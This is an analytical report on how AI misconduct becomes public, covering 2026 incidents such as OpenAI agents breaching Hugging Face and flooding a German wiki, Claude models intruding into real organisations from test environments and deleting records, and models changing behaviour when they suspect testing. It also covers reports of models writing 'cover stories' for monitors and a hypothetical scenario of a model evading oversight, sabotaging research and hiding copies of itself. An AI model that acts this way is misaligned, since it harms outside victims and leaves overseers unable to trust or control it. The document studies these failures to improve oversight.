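Having many users does little to expose a fault that appears only on inputs almost nobody types. Suppose a model misbehaves only after four particular words in a particular order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^16 possible sequences, so if 500 million people each tried a different one every week, they would need 20 million weeks to try them all. Grok's fault also depended on the input, because its instructions made it echo the posts around it, but extremist posts are common enough on X that the fault surfaced within a day. On a platform where such posts were rarer, it might have lasted much longer.

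Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one person to notice. If a chatbot's advice led one user in 1,000 to make a slightly worse decision each week, half a million of ChatGPT's users would be affected, and hardly any of them would have reason to blame the chatbot. The GPT-4o update is the nearest real example, because the people who tried it in the A/B test liked it. They could judge whether an answer pleased them, but not whether the model had become more flattering to everyone. OpenAI explained that the test lacked the right measurements to show this in enough detail. A milder version of the fault might have stayed in the product.

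Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Scheming in the wild* found several that mistook real use for a test and adjusted their behaviour. Public use may therefore not avoid the problem entirely, even though most users are not testing anything. In one transcript a model reasoned, "If the user is testing me, I need to crush this." The researchers warn that such written reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's answers. If it does in these cases, a model that often suspects a test might behave unusually well with ordinary users too. It might also behave better when a researcher repeats a query than in the conversation that prompted the complaint, making a genuine fault look like a false alarm. The study found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The researchers attribute this to sandbagging happening in tests, not in everyday use.

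The users best placed to spot a fault may not be free to report it. Most of the cases the centre recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026), and many developers cannot publish transcripts that contain an employer's code. Even a large failure may become public only in outline. *Scheming in the wild* includes a case at Amazon's cloud business in which a coding agent called Kiro decided to delete and recreate part of the company's systems, causing a 13-hour outage whose full details are not public.

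Some faults in a product are therefore more likely to become public than others, and a lack of complaints is stronger evidence against those faults. A year without complaints about a chatbot on a public network is strong evidence that it does not regularly praise Hitler, but almost no evidence that it lacks a hidden trigger.

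## How did misconduct by unreleased models come to light in 2026?

A model that runs only inside a company lacks the millions of users who could observe GPT-4o and Grok. Yet between July and September 2026, the public learned of a series of incidents in which models had acted without authorisation inside AI companies, usually during tests. These incidents can be used to test the argument that misconduct out of public view tends to stay hidden.

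In some cases the public did not know that the model involved existed. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, was already on sale. OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards in a test that customers could not see.

The table gives the discovery lag, which is the number of days from the event to the day the public heard of it. If an event is dated only to the month, the lag is a range. A dash marks a missing detail.

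| Incident | Date of event | Who detected it | Operator knew | Public knew | Lag in days | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (operator) | 5 and 10 | The victim's announcement |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From 24 May | A moderator, who treated it as spam | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed sources | 4 September | 103 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
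| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | By 20 July | OpenAI | By 20 July | 20 July | – | OpenAI's own post |
| OpenAI agents and a Medicare portal | 18 June | – | By 10 September | September | 84 (to the government) | – |
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | Anthropic (a software registry had caught part of one case) | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | A log search after OpenAI's announcement |
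| Claude model enters third-party systems | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September | 221–251 | Preparations for an outside investigation |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | – | By 18 September | 18 September | 110–140 | An inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 logged events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. They did not know which model powered it, or whether it was a hosted commercial model or open-weight. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

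The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not know this either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies then matched their evidence. On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's own network started an investigation. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the attack, and said it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

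The server name was a clue to the operator in Hugging Face's own evidence. Hugging Face named no suspect in its announcement on 16 July, and it is uncertain whether it would have identified OpenAI by itself. Police might also have followed the clue. An operator that says nothing may therefore still be identified, at least when its agents leave traces on the victim's machines.

Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI might have found out on its own, because its monitoring raised the alert of 19 July and the stored credentials pointed to Hugging Face. But if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI would have had much more control over when the public found out, subject to any legal duty to report.

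OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May one of its teams observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service, and responders found that an unauthorised user had lasting access to it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

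Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on in the weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Several people had each detected something, but nobody had connected what they had found. A company with working monitors and attentive staff can therefore still not know what its systems are doing.

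The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually large, which made it easier to notice. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR and with OpenAI's cooperation, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which attacked Hugging Face. Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers. A smaller event on 26 May drew no such attention. During unrelated research, OpenAI's agents used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI described this in its August report, but Hugging Face's July announcement covers only the later attack.

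The attack on another company also revealed a model that outsiders would otherwise have had little reason to hear of. Most of the activity came from this internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release and only a small number of its staff used.

### The German wiki

The takeover of DSEWiki, a German wiki for programmers, by OpenAI agents shows how far apart detection, attribution and disclosure can be. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before the agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting collections of links on 24 May, and that a human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. It also reports about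 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June.

Someone outside OpenAI had therefore detected the activity within nine days, but nobody outside connected it to the company for almost three more months. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, began looking for stray AI agents on the web after the Hugging Face attack and found the wiki in late August. Seetharaman and Satter reported the group's findings for Reuters on 4 September in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

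The researchers identified OpenAI as the operator from several clues. The users signed themselves as agents, and about half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Together these clues were strong evidence, though each had another possible explanation. Anyone can choose a name or rent space in Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI's staff might have been looking into someone else's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

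Two unnamed people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Other unnamed sources said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said that it had disclosed relevant incidents and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

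The evidence had been on the public internet since May, and until late August the only known outside reaction was to delete it as spam. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand because anyone could have found the evidence, but a company could reasonably have expected nobody to recognise it.

Agent activity on the wiki stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If it did so because of the wiki, someone at OpenAI knew about the problem in June, well before the date that Reuters' sources imply. But the activity could also have stopped because a training run ended, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

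After the researchers published their data, other people could search for similar traces. Axios reported on 10 September that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a few posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link the activity on most of the sites to any company.

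If a private firm's agents wrote some of those posts, the volunteers would have had little chance of finding out. They had started from traces of OpenAI's agents, so they were more likely to find agents that behaved the same way and might have missed those that behaved differently. The German case led to an operator partly because the agents used the operator's name, which was famous enough for people to recognise.

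### Anthropic's old logs

Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified three intrusions by the next day. It examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered outside organisations' real systems, or about one run in 23,500.

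In all six runs, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a contractor, had built the test environments. Anthropic stated in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, four runs attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

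The victims do not seem to have noticed. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected the activity. The same post also says more broadly that the affected organisations had not detected it, but Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so the evidence covers only two of them. One of the three organisations Claude got into was a security company.

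PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, caught part of one incident. Claude had uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. Nothing in the package showed that an AI model had written it during a company's test, so outsiders had no reason to think it was anything but ordinary malware until Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

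The first search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the records, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic explains in its September assessment that it found these in August while collecting material for METR, and that they contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

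This is a much stronger negative result than most outsiders get about a company's internal systems, but a search for internet access would not find a model that had sabotaged files on an internal machine. The second stage also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, and Anthropic found that such judgement can fail. When it ran new monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the PyPI case because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

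Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It conceded that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, given that they were based on what Claude wrote. The September assessment also reports that the model in the most serious case deleted records, which the July post did not mention. A prompt first disclosure can therefore still give the public the wrong idea of what happened. Outsiders could not have corrected the July account because the company held the transcripts.

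The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could afford a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A company that never searches may therefore have nothing to report. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but without a search, even an honest company could have remained unaware of the January intrusion indefinitely.

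An outside tester found another of Anthropic's cases. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident as separate from the others, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute could report the incident because it was running the model itself.

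### Meta, Google and two more cases at OpenAI

Irregular also ran the tests in which a Meta model hacked a real company and Google's Gemini hacked three, so the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are less independent than they appear. They may reflect how one contractor set up its tests as much as how the three developers' models behave.

The shared contractor also meant that information about the problem existed outside any one developer. Irregular knew by 27 July that Claude had attacked real organisations from its test environments. Google confirmed the Gemini case 53 days later, and only after a newspaper asked. How to judge the delay depends largely on whether Google learned of its own case in May, July or September. The four months were mostly a failure of disclosure if it knew in May, but mostly a failure of detection if it learned in September.

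The two remaining cases at OpenAI went very differently. In the first, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, about a model it had built for long tasks and was testing internally. The model had posted to GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. OpenAI reported that it had seen failures its usual tests did not cover, paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Nobody outside the company had accused it of anything, and this is the clearest 2026 case of a company detecting, attributing and disclosing a problem by itself. The incident also ended reassuringly, and OpenAI presented it as evidence for its policy of releasing models in stages. Companies that can choose which incidents to publish have a reason to prefer those they have already fixed.

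The Medicare case took much longer to disclose. It involved an online portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. It happened on 18 June, and the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection and the public the next day. The longer delay may be innocent, since investigators can take weeks to find an old event in their logs. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in the police, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident quiet for long.

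### The September disclosures

After the report on the German wiki, OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Eleven days later, on 16 September, it disclosed six incidents. Outside pressure therefore changed what the company published about other events as well as the wiki.

According to Axios' unnamed sources, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents by 26 September, so the six look like a small part of the total. Nobody outside the companies can check that figure. Many of the incidents arose in adversarial tests, which are designed to provoke a model into misbehaving, and may only show that the tests worked.

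The figure is consistent with Anthropic's finding of only four serious intrusions, because the two counts have different thresholds. A model that briefly evades a monitor in an exercise might count towards the tens of thousands, while Anthropic searched for cases as serious as a break-in at a real organisation. The public knows very little about incidents whose severity falls between these two. If there were 20,000 incidents and one in 100 happened outside a test, that would make 200, many times the number that had become public by the end of September. Both the total and the proportion are assumptions, and companies would need to publish a breakdown for anyone outside to calculate the real number.

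### The strong and weak forms after 2026

The Hugging Face case shows that the public can learn of misconduct by operators it cannot observe. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, when neither it nor the public knew whose agents they were. If the operator had been a secretive firm that nobody had heard of, Hugging Face would have detected the same intrusion and could have published the same announcement.

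The weak form of the claim is better supported. We know how five outside parties reacted: Hugging Face, the wiki's moderator, PyPI, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached. Three noticed something wrong. Only Hugging Face publicly attributed the activity to AI, and none of the five publicly named the operator before the operator or outside researchers did. Five is too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a random sample, but the pattern fits the idea that outsiders can detect misconduct without the operator's help but find it much harder to attribute.

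In most of the cases, attribution and disclosure depended on a known company searching its logs and then choosing to report what it found. These companies were under pressure that an unknown operator would not face. Journalists knew to question Google, researchers recognised OpenAI's name on a wiki, and Anthropic, which had publicly committed itself to safety, faced questions about whether its models had done what OpenAI's had done.

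Some disclosures also led to others. Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI's, which prompted Anthropic to search its logs. While preparing those logs for METR, Anthropic found the January intrusion. The Hugging Face attack also prompted the search that found the German wiki, and that discovery led volunteers to more websites. Hugging Face's success in catching the intruder thus helped bring about at least three other disclosures. If the agents had chosen a target with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might still have traced their activity from its own alert, but the later searches might have started much later or not at all.

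Here too, visible developers may have more known cases simply because they run more AI. OpenAI's experiment in July launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. Few private operators work at this scale, so the 2026 cases cannot show how much of the difference comes from visibility and how much from use.

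### What the sample leaves out

Every one of these incidents involves a famous developer, partly because an event counts as AI misconduct only once someone traces it to an AI system. Until then, the posts on the German wiki were classed as spam and the package on PyPI as malware. Similar events caused by a hidden operator's system could already be public under such labels, and nobody would add them to a list of AI incidents.

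Events that reach beyond the company are also more likely to appear in the sample. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network and eventually gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. This was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it did not affect customer data. OpenAI described it in its August report to give a more complete account. If no outside company had been attacked that month, there would have been no victim to raise the alarm, and OpenAI might not have published a report that could include the incident.

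## What could a private operator run without being noticed?

The best-known AI companies run models that the public cannot use, and some of these are more capable than anything on sale. Outsiders learn about them mainly from what the companies choose to publish, and sometimes from leaks and unnamed employees. Outsiders have even less information about operators with no public product, although most of those operators have much weaker AI.

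### How far ahead are the internal models?

Some gap between internal and released models is normal. Delaney and Acharya (2025) note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spent months testing and refining the models behind them before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Stix and colleagues give older examples. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates human voices, in late 2022 and kept it in-house for over a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

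Nobody outside the companies knows how many unreleased models there are. One indication came in July 2025, when a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. Anthropic says it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" of models it does not intend to release.

Anthropic described one of these, called Model 2, in a risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and staff use both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The improvement is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed increases in ability.

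In September, OpenAI gave a more dramatic sign of the gap between its unreleased and released models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that an unreleased model, more powerful than the company's flagship Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. A proof is unusually good evidence about a hidden model because mathematicians can check it without access to the system. But they can't learn from it how much help the model had, or how the model behaves with internet access.

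On 22 November OpenAI published a more systematic measure, its internal figures for perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure to compare their progress and agree on safety standards. He acknowledged that OpenAI had hesitated to publish the figures because they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) thanked the company for accepting this real disadvantage, which also gives every other developer a reason to keep its own figures private.

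### The debate over keeping models internal

The claim that the gap has become very large comes mostly from unnamed people. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. They also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

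The companies have said much less on the record. A spokesperson for OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson confirmed that their company has models too dangerous to release.

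Two dozen people can reliably report that a debate is taking place, especially if they are part of it. Their accounts are weak evidence of how many colleagues agree with them, because worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. Model 2 and the mathematical results support the claim that stronger internal models exist. The claim about cover stories is harder to assess because outsiders would need the transcripts.

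Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let customers benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would see some of a model's work but could not probe the model freely, so the public would lose much of the scrutiny that exposed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok. Researchers also warn that internal testing and use carry their own risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

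There is a case for some delay. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 by giving access to more than 40 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. But the buffer works only if the developer tells the defenders that the model exists.

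### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues illustrate their two main fears, a loss of human control and hidden power for a few people, with hypothetical scenarios.

The first begins with a company that tells a model to improve its AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so staff give it more computing power and let it run larger parts of the work alone. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and employees who try to change its goal. Getting round a check helps it finish the task, and because training rewards finished tasks, the habit grows stronger. In the extreme case, the model comes to seek resources and avoid oversight whatever its task. Since it also helps build the next generation of models, it could change the training process, sabotage research that might expose it or its successors, and leave hidden copies of itself on the company's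 machines.

Two experiments that Delaney and Acharya cite show that a model can carry a hidden flaw. In 2023 researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 "poisoned" examples to its training data. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. People planted the flaws in both experiments, so neither is evidence that a model would plant one in its successor.

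The likelihood of the first scenario depends partly on how many covert steps the model has to take. If a plan needed 50 changes and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance of completing it unseen would be 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. Even a company with mediocre monitoring might therefore catch a long campaign of sabotage. A single batch of 100 poisoned examples would be much harder to catch. The model would also have to give its successor specific goals, which human researchers cannot yet do reliably.

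The answer also depends on what the model has permission to do. Some public evidence about this has appeared since Stix and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to write code and generate data, which could influence later models if used in training. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's August disclosures included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins that began in April.

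In Apollo's second scenario, the model follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people giving them. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest system. They might plan to abuse it from the start, or begin with legitimate work and drift into abuse. An ordinary conspiracy needs many people, who leave paper trails and may refuse or talk. A group with a sufficiently capable AI workforce would need far fewer people. Stix and colleagues imagine such a group manipulating public opinion, breaking into automated military systems or developing weapons in secret, and eventually overthrowing an elected government.

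The scenario assumes that the AI surpasses top human experts in areas such as persuasion, strategy and hacking, and that the group can keep its lead over rivals long enough to use it. If competitors are only six to 18 months behind, as Anthropic estimated for Mythos, the group would have to act quickly. It would also have to keep its secret inside a company where employees talk to reporters. Mills had two dozen sources, which suggests that the leading companies are not currently good at keeping secrets. Leaks would become less likely if models took over the work of the employees who now know what is going on, or if the leadership restricted access to a handful of people.

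### Who can see a private operator's AI?

Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A private operator with no product can use either a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers and receives requests over the internet, or an open-weight model, which the operator can run itself. This choice largely determines who else could notice misconduct.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented computers | Open-weight model on the operator's own computers |
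|---|---|---|---|
| What the model's provider or developer can see | Requests, answers and account details | Nothing about its use | Nothing about its use |
| What a cloud company can see | Depends on the arrangement | The customer's account and how much computing it uses | Nothing |
| What people affected can see | The effects | The effects | The effects |

A hosting provider can search requests for signs of abuse, compare accounts and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this once an operator has downloaded it. The operator can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and doesn't have to keep logs. If the operator runs the model privately, nobody else has a record that ties any harm to an AI.

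### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

A spying campaign in 2025 showed how much a provider can learn. In mid-September Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

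The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

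Anthropic could piece the small tasks together because they had all passed through its servers. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Each victim would at best have seen one break-in. The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, so a victim might have found little evidence that an AI was running the attack, and even less to connect it with attacks on about 30 organisations. If GTG-1002 had used an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims could have detected the same intrusions, but Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

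Outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. Several security researchers criticised the company for leaving out the technical details, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would have let others check the account or look for the same attackers. Anthropic caught the group only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

Hosting makes monitoring possible, but the provider still has to do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse at the same company. The public learned about it from Anthropic's own risk report in August 2026. A provider less interested in safety might have missed such a lapse or fixed it without telling anyone.

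### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An operator can also run an AI system in public without people recognizing it as AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to change their mind, and award a point, called a delta, to anyone who succeeds. The researchers wanted to test how persuasive AI could be with people who did not know they were in an experiment.

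The accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months, or roughly 15 a day. The forum's moderators later listed 13 accounts that the researchers had used. Some comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The models did what they were asked, and the researchers checked the comments before posting them, so this was misconduct by people using AI.

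The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written them. The second claim depends on the researchers' own reading of the replies, and some users may have had suspicions that they kept to themselves. Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the fake accounts, but it does not seem to have connected them to an AI experiment.

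The experiment came to light because the researchers' study plan required them to tell the moderators afterwards, which they did in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. On 26 April, about five months after the first comments, the moderators publicly told the forum's members. A company or political group doing the same thing would have had no such requirement, and its comments might still be on the forum, passing as the sincere opinions of 13 people.

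Using hosted models did not expose the experiment either. The researchers used two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Their instructions falsely told the models that the Reddit users had given informed consent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have intervened. A provider looking at the requests would have seen someone asking for help with polite arguments, a common and legitimate use of a chatbot. Unlike GTG-1002's requests, which contained signs of hacking, the text of a persuasive comment does not show whether its readers have agreed to take part in an experiment.

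### What limits a hidden operator?

Building a leading model in secret is difficult because it is so expensive. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of the largest training runs in 2025 at close to $1 billion. Developers also need scarce chips, some of which are subject to export controls, and researchers whose departure from other companies would attract attention. Large purchases of chips and electricity may also leave traces. A completely unknown company is therefore unlikely to have its own frontier model, although a government could hide one more easily.

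These costs protect the public much less against operators who use somebody else's model. The Zurich researchers did not have to train a model, and neither does an operator who downloads an open-weight one. An operator could also steal a model. The leak at xAI involved access to dozens of internal models at once, and a thief who copied the weights of a leading model could run it without the developer's monitoring. Running a large model for many agents still takes expensive hardware, but far less than training one.

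Systems that affect other people also leave evidence. Hugging Face saw the attack on its servers, and the Zurich comments were on a public website from the day they were posted. This evidence is most useful when the harm is obvious and the victims talk to each other. It is much less useful when each person sees only one refusal, as with the credit-scoring model described earlier. It does not help when an agent deletes its own operator's files and nobody else is harmed.

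A third limit is the quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests into one figure. The best open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 according to Xiaomi. Hidden operators who depended on open-weight models were therefore almost 12 points behind the best public product, and further behind whatever the leading companies had in-house. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, they will appear first inside well-known companies.

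A model that scores fewer points is not proportionally less dangerous. A lag matters a great deal when the target has a better model for its defence, as a large technology company might, but less when the target is a small firm with no security staff or a Reddit user who assumes that the other person is human. Llama 3.1 405B was already behind the best models when the Zurich researchers used it. Open-weight models also improve, so a fixed lag only delays hidden operators. If they are a year behind in late 2026, they will have models roughly as capable as the one GTG-1002 used to attack about 30 organisations, and no provider will be able to see what they are doing.

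## What does the public learn about military and intelligence AI?

The leading AI companies sell frontier models to the US armed forces, which therefore do not need to build their own in secret or settle for an open-weight one. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and it now runs commercial frontier models on classified networks. Officials discuss some of this freely. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him on which models are most popular with users of Maven, a system that picks out objects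 in images and video. The public can therefore often find out that a military AI system exists and who supplied the model, but it is much harder to learn what the system has done.

### How classification affects detection, attribution and disclosure

Someone whose house is destroyed by a missile knows about the missile, but cannot tell whether the target came from an officer, a database or a language model. People may never notice that an intelligence agency has wrongly marked them for surveillance.

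The operator's own staff are better placed to recognise an error, but they often lack the facts they need. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Sullivan adds that analysts and commanders tend to see what they expect to see. If a commander believes a strike hit a militant and nobody can safely visit the site, the AI system that suggested the target may be judged correct when it was wrong.

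Even the developer may not know whether its model was used in a particular operation. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including to identify targets. The Decoder reports that the military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note saying that one was a school.

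Anthropic caught the hackers it called GTG-1002 because it could search their requests. A developer has less freedom to search requests on a classified network. OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will help the government, and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". These employees may see misconduct that nobody else outside the government would see, but they could not publish what they saw.

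Classification has its greatest effect on disclosure. Staff who reveal secrets without permission risk prosecution, although the law gives them some official channels for complaints. The government can keep evidence from a court by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information whose release would endanger national security. Researchers cannot test the systems and have few records to study. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has noted that the Defense Department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies submit. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems.

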